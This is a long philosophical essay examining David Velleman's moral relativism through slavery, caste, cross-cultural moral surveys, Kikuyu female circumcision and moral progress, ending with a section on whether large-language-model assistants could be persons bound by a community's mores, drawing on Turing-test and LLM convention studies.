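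He finds that people value this capacity in one another. He thinks love usually includes amazement that a particular, finite creature has such bottomless depth. Someone visiting a museum may prefer the company of a pleasant stranger to going alone. A lonely person misses the awareness of others, and someone who enjoys solitude takes pleasure in her own. Velleman concludes that people who are free to choose will favour ways of life that let them enjoy solitude, friendship, love and sex, and that these are unlikely to be moral black holes.

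Velleman offers no ethnographic evidence that these responses occur everywhere, and only hopes that his readers will agree. Readers can easily agree about loneliness and companionship, but it is less clear that people everywhere marvel at one another's inner depths, since he accepts Geertz's description of Bali as a place where social life plays down the individual.

A further problem is that people can value someone's awareness without treating her well. Humiliation depends on objective self-awareness as much as love does, because nobody can humiliate a creature that has no idea how others see it. Velleman says that dogs aren't ashamed to be seen mating because they are incapable of shame. A master who enjoys humiliating his servant enjoys the servant's awareness of him. Other masters may be good friends to one another and never think of befriending their servants.

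### Caste and slavery

Velleman limits his argument to people who are free to converge by themselves, rather than "herded together by powerful individuals or interest groups". Slavery fails this condition because slave owners keep people in their place by force.

Velleman can reasonably say that avoiding a threatened punishment doesn't count as a benefit in his sense of "mutual benefit." An enslaved man gains something by obeying, since he avoids a whipping, but he gains only by comparison with what his owner threatens to do. If that counted, every robbery would be mutually beneficial, because the victim prefers losing his money to losing his life.

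The condition rescues the argument from an obvious counterexample, but makes it apply to far fewer communities. Many communities have kept slaves, and there can't have been many without powerful individuals or interest groups. If the argument doesn't apply to them, it can't explain why their mores should be recognisably moral. Yet in the previous chapter Velleman assumes that the mores of actual communities are always recognisably moral, and says that ways of life tend to be so "by their very nature".

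Caste is a harder case because a caste system could conceivably begin as the split between the Blues and the Greens did, with nobody herding anyone. Suppose that each caste knows what work and how much deference to expect from the others, that every caste does better than it would if they had no dealings with each other, and that people find friends and fall in love within their own caste. This system seems to meet all of Velleman's conditions. He could object that it discourages friendship and love between castes, but most communities restrict whom people may marry, so he can't require a way of life to be free of such restrictions. Actual caste systems have also relied on violence, and to that extent they resemble slavery.

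Velleman doesn't deny that ways of life like these could count as moral, and says that what we recognise as moral in other communities may be "horrifically or appallingly" misguided. This concedes a good deal, because calling a way of life recognisably moral only classifies it, much as one can recognise a terrible poem as a poem. A society of slaveholders may have norms about honesty, courage and the care of children, and so be far from a moral black hole, yet still treat some of its members as property. The argument offers little reassurance to people who worry about relativism, because they usually worry about that kind of society, not about one without any idea of right and wrong.

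The word "misguided" also needs explanation, because it suggests that the community has got something wrong. If Velleman means only that its morality is misguided by our standards, its members could say the same about ours. If he means more, he needs a standard that isn't merely local. He thinks there is such a standard for comparing ways of life, but it measures how well people can understand one another, and he insists that it isn't a moral standard.

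### Wong's limits

David Wong's relativism allows for firmer criticism than Velleman's. Kauppinen compares the two because neither thinks that anything goes. Both base the limits partly on what moralities are for. Velleman thinks a way of life enables people to understand one another, while Wong holds in *Natural Moralities* that moralities help people to cooperate and guide them towards worthwhile lives.

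Wong uses this function to decide which moralities are adequate, so a community can have a morality that fails the test. He thinks that, given human nature, an adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, under which people should return good for good. People must also be able to justify the morality to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. If a caste system rests on the false belief that some people are born with inferior minds, Wong can call the system inadequate even if everyone in it understands everyone else. Velleman's considerations about human nature, coordination and the value of persons support only a prediction about which moralities are likely to develop.

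But Wong's limits bring him closer to absolutism. He holds that every adequate morality must contain a norm of reciprocity. That looks like a necessarily ubiquitous moral norm, and Velleman says a relativist has to deny that there are any. Wong must also explain why a community should care whether its morality performs its function well.

It isn't clear that his limits would rule out the 7–3 split either. The Blues and the Greens both get something from each agreement, and a Blue could honestly tell a Green that she would get nothing if she alone asked for more. The Green could reply that 5–5 would work just as well if everyone adopted it. Whether the Blue has justified the convention to her depends on what counts as a justification, and requiring a justification to treat both sides fairly already assumes a moral standard.

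### Evidence from sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) surveys communities to find out whether they share moral themes, which Velleman doesn't do. It tests a theory that morality consists of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider seven types of behaviour morally good. The table gives examples of each from the instructions for the study's coders.

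| Type of behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death |
| Helping one's group | Working in a team, siding with one's group in a dispute |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour, seeking revenge for an injury, forgiving people who apologise |
| Bravery | Withstanding pain, being heroic in battle |
| Respect for superiors | Obeying those higher up in a hierarchy |
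| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource instead of fighting over it |
| Respect for property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |

The researchers used a large archive of ethnographies and a sample of 60 societies from six world regions. The archive's designers had chosen the sample to be as representative as possible. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and looked for signs that people in the society considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

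They had 962 observations, and in 961 of them people approved of the behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs indicated that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues conclude that the seven behaviours are plausible candidates for universal moral rules, and that their results don't support the more extreme versions of relativism.

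The near-unanimous result is less impressive given how the coders worked. Under their instructions, they counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Ethnographers are likely to use such phrases when they describe people who value these things, so the method made approval easy to find. The coders also often disagreed at first. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 overall but only 0.14 for fairness, mainly because the third coder had counted sharing in general. They settled these differences by discussion.

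The study also doesn't show that every society has all seven values. On average, the researchers found 4.4 of them per society, and they found fairness in significantly fewer societies than any other value. A society may value fairness even if its ethnographer didn't write about it, but the lack of a record isn't evidence that it does.

The theory is also hard to refute. According to it, people may condemn a cooperative act that gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the exception in Chuuk similarly, saying that admiration for a show of dominance outweighed respect for property. With seven values to choose from, one could probably explain most exceptions this way.

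Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, replaced most of the hand-coding with software that analyses the words in a text. They extended the research to 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most of them. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first result came from an unusual set of societies. But counting words can show only that ethnographers discuss a subject, which is weaker evidence of what people approve of than a careful reading.

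Both studies also depend on what earlier ethnographers chose to record. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on belief in divine punishment, warns that research using coded ethnographies suffers from systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to be more representative and wrote their own coding scheme, but they couldn't fill gaps in the ethnographies.

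The list of seven also leaves out part of morality. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that it neglects disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and colleagues exclude purity because they see no connection between it and cooperation. Their results therefore can't show whether communities agree about, for example, forbidden foods, which some people take as seriously as theft.

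With these reservations, the evidence supports Velleman's expectation of shared themes. It also fits his concession that recognisably moral ways of life can be appalling. A caste system could score well on respect for superiors, loyalty to one's group and care for one's family. Fairness might not count against it either. Curry and colleagues explain that the sides can solve a bargaining problem by dividing the resource in proportion to their power, which gives them equal shares only if they are equally powerful.

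The findings could also be a problem for Velleman. If the seven values solve problems that every human community faces, perhaps every community must have them, which would make them the necessarily ubiquitous moral norms that he says don't exist. His best reply is that they are too general for anyone to follow as norms. Revenge and forgiveness both count as reciprocity, so a community that demands one would share the same value as a community that demands the other. In earlier research that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for relatives to avenge a wrong, and only 38 considered it a duty. All of these societies may well approve of helping one's family, but a woman whose brother has been killed needs to know whether helping means taking revenge, which depends on where she lives.

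## Dissent, reform and moral progress

If a woman's duty to avenge her brother depends on where she lives, it may seem that nobody could be right to reject their own community's customs. That would be a serious fault in an account of morality, because reformers such as the abolitionists often began by opposing what most people around them accepted. Velleman addresses the problem with his hardest example, female circumcision among the Kikuyu of Kenya. He chose that term because it is common and fairly neutral, though he considers it far from ideal. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, calls the practice female genital mutilation.

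Velleman says that the Kikuyu may have reasons for the practice, but he doesn't say that it is right. He thinks any such reasons come from their way of life, as do Westerners' reasons to abominate it. In his view, asking whose reasons are the real ones makes no more sense than asking for directions without a starting point.

The Kikuyu may also have reasons to give up the practice, for instance if it violates other Kikuyu mores. An outsider who finds such a conflict can tell them "You have reason to abolish that practice" and point to the considerations that might move them. She can also start the conversation before she knows of any conflict, hoping to find one. But she can't tell a Kikuyu mother that she has reason to spare her daughter if nothing in the Kikuyu way of life supports this. Velleman recommends humility because the conversation may end without any common ground.

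This limits what outsiders can truly say about other people's reasons, not what they may do. A Westerner who shelters a girl fleeing the ceremony acts on her own reasons and doesn't have to believe that the girl's parents share them.

### The girls' suffering

Kauppinen agrees that the Western way of life gives the Kikuyu no reasons, but points out that universalists never thought it did. In his view, any reason the Kikuyu have to give up the operation lies in the suffering it causes the girls.

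Velleman can accept much of this. He thinks all people are averse to pain, so it would be surprising if any community gave no weight to a daughter's pain. Kikuyu parents who had the operation performed presumably knew that it hurt and thought the pain was worth bearing. A visitor could argue with them about whether it was, in terms they already accepted, by asking what the operation achieved and what it did to a woman's health.

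Velleman and the universalist would disagree about a community in which a girl's pain really did count for very little. The universalist would say that her suffering was as strong a reason there as anywhere else, and that the others failed to see it. Velleman would have to say that it was a weak reason, unless something else in their way of life gave it weight. Since most parents love their children, such a community may never have existed, and the two sides could easily agree about what actual parents have reason to do, but they would still disagree about why. The universalist's explanation seems better here, because it doesn't make the girl's claim to protection depend on what her elders happen to care about.

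### What the Kikuyu think

In the 1920s most Kikuyu saw the operation as an essential step from childhood to adulthood and treated women who had not undergone it as outcasts. Jomo Kenyatta, who later became Kenya's first prime minister, wrote in *Facing Mount Kenya* (1938) that members of the tribe could not yet imagine an initiation without it. He said that for them, abolishing the operation meant abolishing a whole institution with educational, social, moral and religious importance.

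Even then the Kikuyu were divided. Missionaries had campaigned against the practice since about 1906, and in 1928 one church began to require its baptised members to swear that they opposed it. The Kikuyu Central Association, a political organisation, made defending the practice part of an election platform. A family's decision about a daughter became a sign of loyalty either to the church or to the association. The campaign thus gave opponents of British rule a new reason to keep the practice, which suggests that outsiders should be humble about the effects of their criticism as well as its truth.

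Since then the practice has almost disappeared among Kikuyu girls. The table gives figures from UNICEF's *A Profile of Female Genital Mutilation in Kenya* for the Kikuyu and two other Kenyan peoples.

| | Kikuyu | Kisii | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and girls aged 15–49 who had undergone the practice, 2014 | 15% | 84% | 94% |
| Girls aged 15–19 who had undergone it, 1984 | 45% | 100% | 98% |
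| Girls aged 15–19 who had undergone it, 2014 | 1% | 68% | 91% |
| Women and girls aged 15–49 who had heard of it and thought it should stop, 2014 | 97% | 87% | 17% |

Some families may have concealed the practice from interviewers, since Kenya banned it in 2011, and some of the teenagers may have undergone it later. But these problems could hardly explain a fall from 45% to 1%. By 2015, when Velleman published his second edition, the Kikuyu generally did not say that there was nothing wrong with the practice, although they say this in his example. His description fits the Kikuyu of Kenyatta's time much better.

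The Kenyan Somalis would make a harder example. Only 17% of the women wanted the practice to stop, and more than 80% of both women and men believed that their community required it. Among the Kisii, most girls still underwent the practice although most women opposed it, perhaps because each family was afraid to be the first to stop. In such a community, people who object to the practice already have the ordinary attitude on their side, and they mainly need to get families to stop together.

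### How a dissenter can have reasons

Velleman writes as if every person belonged to exactly one well-defined community, and admits that this is false. In *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, a University of Vienna dissertation, Sodoma (2019) argues that such simplifications do more harm than relativists realise. They hide the conflicts within communities that lead to change, and relativists who rely on them risk unintentionally siding with a community's more privileged members. If someone says that the Kikuyu approve of a custom, for example, we should ask which Kikuyu approve of it. Sodoma doesn't think that relativism depends on these simplifications, and she expects relativists to explain change better without them.

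Once we allow for conflict, a dissenter can draw on several kinds of reasons. She may find, for example, that one of the community's mores conflicts with another. Suppose parents are expected to protect their daughters' ability to bear children. A mother who learns that the operation can make childbirth more dangerous has a reason against it that her neighbours should recognise, even if none of them has drawn that conclusion.

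She can also appeal to the attitudes that support the custom. If people value initiation because it teaches girls what they need to know as women, she can argue that they could teach this without the operation. According to UNICEF, Kenya's programme against the practice encourages girls to go through all their community's accepted rites of passage without the cutting. People have come to imagine initiation without cutting, which Kenyatta thought his contemporaries could not do.

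A dissenter whose neighbours reject all such arguments may still need to make sense to herself. Kauppinen explains that, on Velleman's view, if she couldn't understand herself doing what everyone expected, she might have a stronger reason to do something others couldn't understand. For example, a woman who remembers her own initiation with horror may be unable to see herself as someone who would put her daughter through it.

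This matters for someone who stands alone, since she doesn't need anyone's agreement. But it helps the other side equally, because a grandfather who can't make sense of himself as the head of a family with uninitiated daughters has the same kind of reason to insist on the ceremony. The woman has a reason to refuse, but she may not be able to justify her refusal to the others, because Velleman thinks justifications have to end in attitudes that are in some way ordinary.

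Sodoma discusses a more extreme case from Gilbert Harman, the relativist who explains morality as an implicit agreement reached by bargaining. Harman imagines a society with hereditary slavery in which nothing in the masters' shared moral understanding counts against it. He thinks a wish for coherence would still weigh a little against the system, because treating people differently by birth is arbitrary, but habit and self-interest might outweigh it. If the slaves organise and threaten to revolt, the masters may then have reason to accept a new understanding that includes the slaves.

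Velleman could say something similar. Masters rely on slaves to play their part in familiar routines, and if the slaves stop, the masters' way of life no longer makes sense to them. Dissenters could so create new reasons for change. But the masters would then have a reason to change only once the slaves were strong enough to disrupt their lives, whereas an abolitionist thinks they had one all along.

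### A standard for ways of life

Calling a reform progress requires a standard by which the new way of life is better than the old one. Velleman expects to shock other relativists by saying that such a standard exists and that a community's perspective can be backward, and not merely as seen from another perspective. The drive toward sociality leads every community to develop a way of life that lets its members understand one another. Some ways of life do this better than others, so they are more advanced with respect to an aim that all communities share.

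To compare two communities, we should therefore ask how well their members have converged on reasons for acting and feeling, and how well these reasons help them understand themselves as creatures with a partly fixed human nature.

Sodoma thinks this resolves an apparent contradiction. A standard of progress has to go beyond the norms of particular communities, but relativists deny that there are moral norms independent of all communities. Velleman takes his standard from his explanation of why local norms bind people, so he doesn't need to bring one in from outside. Sodoma points out that other relativists could do the same if they think moralities serve a function. David Wong, for example, could count a change as progress if it made a morality better at helping people cooperate and organise their own motives. She finds no comparable standard in Harman, who doesn't say why one bargain would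 be an advance on another.

Sodoma explains the standard with an example from Velleman's *How We Get Along*. Over history, societies have tended to drop distinctions between people that they turned out not to need. If a shopkeeper treats customers the same way whatever their sex, race or caste, everyone has fewer routines to learn. Velleman counts this change as rational progress because he holds that simpler explanations generally give more understanding. People find out which distinctions they can do without by trying new routines and seeing whether they can follow them without pretending to be something they are not.

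This explains why equality might make people easier to understand, but simplicity alone doesn't favour treating people well. A court that flogged commoners and spared nobles could simplify its procedure as much by flogging everyone as by flogging no one.

### Why a better way of life gives outsiders no reasons

Velleman says that even if one community's way of life is more advanced, it can't provide reasons to people who live differently. This may seem odd, since people usually have reason to adopt something better.

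A comparison with travel hubs may help. A city with a large railway station is a better starting point for most journeys than a mountain village, and this is true for everyone, including the villagers. But a villager can't use an instruction to take the train from platform four. He needs directions that begin at his own door. If he wants to move somewhere with better connections, he also has to start from where he is, and the easiest city for him to reach may not be the easiest for someone in another valley.

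According to Velleman, when a community changes for reasons, its members must be able to make sense of the change in light of how they already live, so where the community ends up depends on where it began. One community might keep its initiation ceremony but drop the operation, while another, in which the ceremony had already lost its importance, might give up both. Both changes could be reasonable, and the communities could end up different but equally advanced.

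People may also be unable to reason their way to a better way of life. Sodoma mentions what Velleman calls a "rational dead-end", in which a person can see a more rational way to be but has no rational way of getting there. But a timid man can become braver by first thinking of himself as brave. Perhaps reformers can sometimes lead a community out of a dead end in a similar way, by behaving as if the new way of life already existed.

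Outsiders can help by offering ideas. Velleman recommends that people who live differently explain to one another how they understand themselves, listen, and then consider at home whether anything they learned would help them understand themselves better by living differently. A Kikuyu mother might get the idea of refusing the operation from a missionary or a teacher, and then find reasons for refusing in her own way of life. UNICEF found that 58% of Kenyan women and girls without any education had undergone the practice, compared with 12% of those with secondary schooling or more. These figures don't show how often mothers came to refuse in this way, because schooling is also associated with wealth, city life and membership of particular peoples.

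### Repressive but easy to understand

The most obvious difficulty for Velleman's standard is that a rigid society may be very easy to understand. If everyone's clothes show their rank and everyone follows a fixed script for speaking to superiors, people will rarely be puzzled by one another. Such a repressive society could meet the standard better than a free one in which people keep trying new ways to live.

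Velleman can answer that people also have to understand themselves as human beings. If servants must hide their resentment, their masters may predict their actions without knowing what they feel, and the servants may have no accepted way to express those feelings. His standard also does not reward surveillance. Sodoma argues that an intelligible way of life can leave room for privacy and politeness, because people need these to get along without pretence.

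Sodoma improves this answer by taking the closing of "hermeneutical gaps" as a model of moral progress. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses this phrase for places where a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their own experience. Her best-known example is sexual harassment. Before women had a name for it, a woman who left her job because of her employer's advances could find it hard to explain why, even to herself. The men who ran the office may have found life there intelligible. Once people had the concept, both she and her colleagues could understand what had happened. By Velleman's standard, this is progress because it made her experience easier to understand, which is related to why the change mattered to her.

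But some injustices don't depend on a failure of understanding. A torturer may understand his victim very well, and people can keep to an unfair convention even if everyone knows exactly what the others want and will settle for.

### Harmony instead of intelligibility

Sarkissian (2022), in *Well functioning daos and moral relativism*, proposes a different test, drawn from early Confucian thought. A dao is a guiding way of life, and the Confucian dao centres on the *li*, which range from funeral rites to table manners. By following the *li*, people make their meaning clear and show respect for others, so Sarkissian compares these practices to Velleman's shared stock of actions.

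The Confucians also wanted the *li* to bring about harmony, which they distinguished from conformity. As Sarkissian understands it, harmony requires people to express divergent views, accommodate one another where they can, and keep up their shared projects even where they can't agree. The paper ends with an invented conversation between Confucius and Velleman. Confucius argues that if people want to understand one another because they have a drive to live together, then a dao works well when it lets them keep living together despite their disagreements. The fictional Velleman objects that harmony is only one of the things communities value, and that some prefer self-expression.

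Confucius has the stronger argument here. Velleman derives the need for intelligibility from the drive toward sociality, so it is strange to judge a way of life only by how intelligible it makes people to one another and not by whether they manage to live together. Confucius's test also deals better with the repressive society, which makes life easy to understand by preventing people from expressing their disagreements.

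It doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. A family might let its daughters object to the ceremony, listen to them kindly, and then expect them to go through with it. Such a family could stay together for generations. Sarkissian could say that this isn't harmony unless the daughters' views have some influence on what happens. But the more fairness he builds into harmony, the more it looks like a moral standard for every community, which Velleman would have to reject.

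### When reform makes life harder to understand

Sarkissian also argues that Velleman's view has a conservative implication. If shared practices change too quickly, people will stop understanding one another, so a morality that works well should encourage its members to preserve them. Confucius accepted silk hats in place of the traditional hemp ones because there were economic reasons for the change and the ceremony worked as well as before. But he rejected the new habit of bowing at the top of the temple steps instead of at the bottom, because the bow was a way of asking permission to go up, and people who bowed at the top had taken that permission for granted.

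To abolish an injustice, reformers often have to change what gestures mean. When former slaves stop lowering their eyes, their former masters may mistake this for insolence. The former slaves may not know whether a white neighbour's friendliness is sincere. People may find one another harder to understand for decades.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for the standard. Suppose we could score how well people understand one another from 0 to 100. The score is 80 under the old order, drops to 50 for 25 years after the reform, then rises to 90 and stays there. Over those 25 years, the community loses 30 × 25 = 750 points compared with the old order. It then gains only 10 points a year, so it makes up the loss 75 years later, a century after the reform began.

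Velleman's standard ranks the final way of life above the original one, but he doesn't say how to count the years in between. The case for freeing slaves surely doesn't depend on how we count them. It is also unclear why people who will live only through those years should support the reform, if their reasons come from a need to understand the people they live with now.

### Is it moral progress?

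Because his standard isn't a moral one, Velleman can use it and remain a relativist, as Sodoma agrees. But for the same reason, it is doubtful that he has explained moral progress. A tax code can become clearer without becoming fairer, and a morality might likewise become better at making people intelligible without becoming less cruel.

Velleman expects the two kinds of improvement to go together, because the need to be understood comes from a drive to live with others. This may often be true, as it was with sexual harassment. But when they diverge, he has to count the more intelligible way of life as the more advanced one. He can't avoid this by adding that progress must also reduce cruelty, because he would then be judging every community by a moral norm.

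The standard is also of little use to reformers. Velleman warns that philosophers can't tell by looking at two communities which is more intelligible to its members, and he sees no point in appealing to the standard in a debate. People can only take part in a way of life and try to improve it. So nobody knows whether the Kikuyu understand themselves and one another better than they did in 1984. They may, or the loss of a shared initiation may have made it harder for the generations to understand each other. The Kikuyu women who told interviewers that the practice should stop probably didn't think they had to settle that question first.

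## Whether an AI could be bound by a community's way of life

Velleman derives the force of reasons from a human drive, but he doesn't think only human beings could be persons. He says some of the higher apes might be persons too, if they have objective self-awareness. So his account doesn't rule out in advance that a machine could be a person.

The obvious candidates today are assistants built on large language models. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Designers then train it further, so that it answers as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. To have reasons for acting on Velleman's view, such an assistant would have to meet three conditions:

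- It has a conception of itself, which it enacts.
- It aims to be understood.
- It deals regularly with others who interpret it.

Assistants meet the last condition in a sense, since users constantly interpret and reply to their answers. But a user who can't understand an assistant can end the conversation, whereas a villager has to go on living among neighbours who can't understand him. Whether this difference matters to the assistant depends on whether it aims to be understood.

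### Passing for a person

The best-known evidence comes from recent versions of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Another 205 people later played 396 games of fifteen minutes. Jones and Bergen told all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave some the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human, which would be 50% if judges were guessing.

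| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |

Judges mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings, and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well someone's behaviour fits the judge's idea of a human being, so a machine can seem more human than a real person.

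This is close to what Velleman calls generosity. But the human players, who presumably have the drive toward sociality, lost nearly three-quarters of their games against GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona. So how well someone meets expectations doesn't measure how much they aim to be understood.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, use the test to find out whether a machine can credibly present itself as a member of a particular social world. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because it had less Finnish text to learn from, and because earlier research had found that even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns. But in 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small enough that the result would also fit judges who were right about two-thirds of the time.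 In 23 assessments made during the games, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of those assessments were correct.

Someone can display membership in a community without being bound by its mores, as an undercover policeman does in a gang. Velleman would add that the policeman, like the musician who puts on a banker's suit, may not stay detached for long. But the policeman already wants others to be able to interpret him, and we don't know whether a language model wants that.

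Machines have done worse in other experiments. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more strictly with the older GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for the human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, looked for differences that judges might be missing. They showed people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, with one answer written by a person and the other by a model. A simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation and typing errors could tell human answers from GPT-5's about 93% of the time. Human judges did only slightly better than chance, especially when they had to pick out the human answer. GPT-5 did far better than the judges at the same task.

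A difference that people don't notice may not affect how well they get along with a machine, but it does affect what we can infer from the machine's success. If two kinds of answer seem alike only because readers overlook the differences, the resemblance is weak evidence that similar aims produced them.

Passing the tests also differs from making oneself understood. An assistant that says it is a program fails Turing's test immediately, even though users can understand it better once they know. In Velleman's social version of the test, someone passes if others accept them as fit to deal with, and an assistant might do that without deceiving anyone.

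### Settling on a convention

If assistants dealt mainly with one another, they might develop mores of their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a simple case. In each run, 24 copies of a language model played a game in randomly chosen pairs. Each copy had to name one of ten letters, and its score went up if its partner named the same letter and down otherwise. It saw the results of its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

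The researchers tested four models. With three, the whole population had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose copies had shown no preference before they began to play. Once a group had settled, a minority that always named a different letter could convert everyone else if it was large enough. The size required depended on which letters were competing.

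This resembles how communities converge in Velleman's account, without anyone directing them. But the prompt asked the model to predict, as an outside observer, what a player would do next, and the researchers used this prediction as the player's move. A convention can therefore arise among systems that only predict one another's behaviour. Flint Ashery and colleagues also reproduced how agreement developed with a simple mathematical model in which players use remembered words to guess the next one.

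A follow-up, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), simulated large groups without live models. It used the probabilities with which four models had chosen each of two words after a given history of play, and a list of probabilities does not aim to be understood.

The game couldn't have revealed such an aim anyway, because a player could only name a letter. When a person who wants others to understand him fails, he tries something else, such as rephrasing what he said or asking what the other person took him to mean. An experiment would give better evidence of this aim if models did the same without instructions or a score, and kept doing it when it interfered with another task. Even then, we would have to rule out that they were only imitating people who do it.

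### Acting on a picture of oneself

The condition about self-conceptions has better support. Velleman notes that computer scientists found they had to give a program a model of the person it was meant to simulate. His preferred explanation is that people need such a model too, since each of them acts on a representation of who he is. The alternative is that the program needs one because it isn't a person. If people do need one, he says, a person and a computer would pass the Turing test in the same way.

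The effect of personas fits the discovery well. A few lines about an introverted young person doubled GPT-4.5's success. But the researchers wrote those lines, and Ben Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models are less able to work out for themselves what it takes to seem human. The Finnish experiment weakens this point, because Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own role and added only an instruction about the length of its answers. The model came up with a Finn aged 18 to 35 who makes small mistakes, is sometimes evasive and types quickly on a phone.

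These characters last for a single game. Research on the assistant is more relevant, because designers train the model to be that character by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the assistant to a direction in the model's activation space, the space of its possible internal numerical states as it processes text. Roughly, this axis runs from states that belong to the assistant to states that belong to characters unlike it. Users can deliberately push the model away from the assistant, and it can also drift away in some ordinary conversations.

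The character also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed the assistant's direction in the same way for different languages and compared each with the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. In the latter, the measured difference between the assistant and contrasting roles was also only about half as large.

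These findings suggest that a model represents the assistant, but they don't show that it represents *itself* as the assistant. A novelist's idea of her heroine may shape every line the heroine speaks without being an idea of the novelist. Velleman requires objective self-awareness, and a model could have a direction that separates one character from others without having that awareness.

On Velleman's theory, people who notice they are acting out of character are puzzled, and they either stop or revise their idea of who they are. If an assistant drifted out of character and then returned to it without prompting, or explained why it had changed, that would also be some evidence that it aims to make sense. Drift alone isn't evidence against such an aim, since people also get carried away in conversation.

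Self-knowledge is a further difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues asked the judges to explain their choices, GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its answers. People judged less accurately, but their explanations matched better. Velleman thinks that agents know what they are doing, so this mismatch counts against GPT-5, but only slightly, because sorting texts is a rather special task and he also thinks that people shape their behaviour mostly unconsciously.

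### Outside every frame of reference

None of this evidence establishes that current assistants aim to be understood, so one can reasonably hold that they have no reasons at all. Velleman says that without the drive toward sociality, everything is "normatively weightless". An assistant without the drive could know the mores of every community, but only as an ethnographer knows foreign ones, and unlike the ethnographer, it would have no community of its own.

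Such an assistant could still tell people what they have reason to do. A car's navigation system can correctly tell the driver to turn left, although it isn't trying to get anywhere. Similarly, an assistant can guide a user in Greenwich Village by telling them that Arendt is admirable. But if "wrong" means "wrong for us", an assistant that calls something wrong isn't part of that "us".

Some philosophers have denied on other grounds that language models are agents. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require an agent's actions and goals to depend constantly on its history, its surroundings and a repertoire that it can adapt. They concluded that the models of that time did not meet this requirement, but thought that models with added memory, planning and tools might. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call language models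 "interlocutor automata" and argue that a person and a model together can produce new forms of agency. On Velleman's view, neither tools nor a human partner would be enough, because a program can plan for weeks and find its own means without caring whether anyone can make sense of it.

An assistant also wouldn't be bound by local customs if it followed them only because its training rewarded it for doing so. If it conformed only to obtain approval, it would be applying one rule everywhere, which is to do whatever people approve of. It would treat local mores as circumstances to consider when applying that rule.

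If this is right, all the reasons that bear on how the system behaves are reasons for its designers. They belong to communities, and they can ask whether their neighbours would resent a program that pretends to be human, as the programs in the Turing tests did. They couldn't excuse themselves by saying the system should have known better. Writing moral arguments into its instructions may help, but only because the text affects its output, not because the system is persuaded by them.

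### A character that comes to have reasons

The other possibility is that a trained character becomes an agent. Velleman thinks human beings became agents when they began to shape their behaviour to fit schemas that others used to interpret them. Training might do something similar. At first the assistant is only a description that the designers want the model's answers to fit. If the model came to use that description as a conception of itself, and acted on it in order to be understood by others, the model would meet Velleman's conditions. It wouldn't matter that the designers had given it the aim of being understood, since people don't choose their drive toward sociality either.

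Velleman's remark about the Turing test leaves room for an AI to be bound by a community's way of life, but doesn't establish that it could be. He says that a person and a computer would both act on a representation of who they are, but not why they would. The US Navy wanted its automated detailer to be a believable correspondent, but that aim was the Navy's. Similarly, an instruction manual can be easy to understand because its writers worked to make it so, though the manual itself has no aims. Someone who thinks that a trained character has reasons must show that the aim of being understood now belongs to the character.

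If it did, the designers would be somewhat like parents. They would give the character its first idea of itself, but what it had reason to do would then depend on the way of life it shared with those it dealt with. They would care that the character stayed much the same from one conversation to the next, because it could hardly enact a conception of itself if it disappeared whenever a user changed the subject. The designers could still have reasons of their own to stop the character from doing something it had reason to do.

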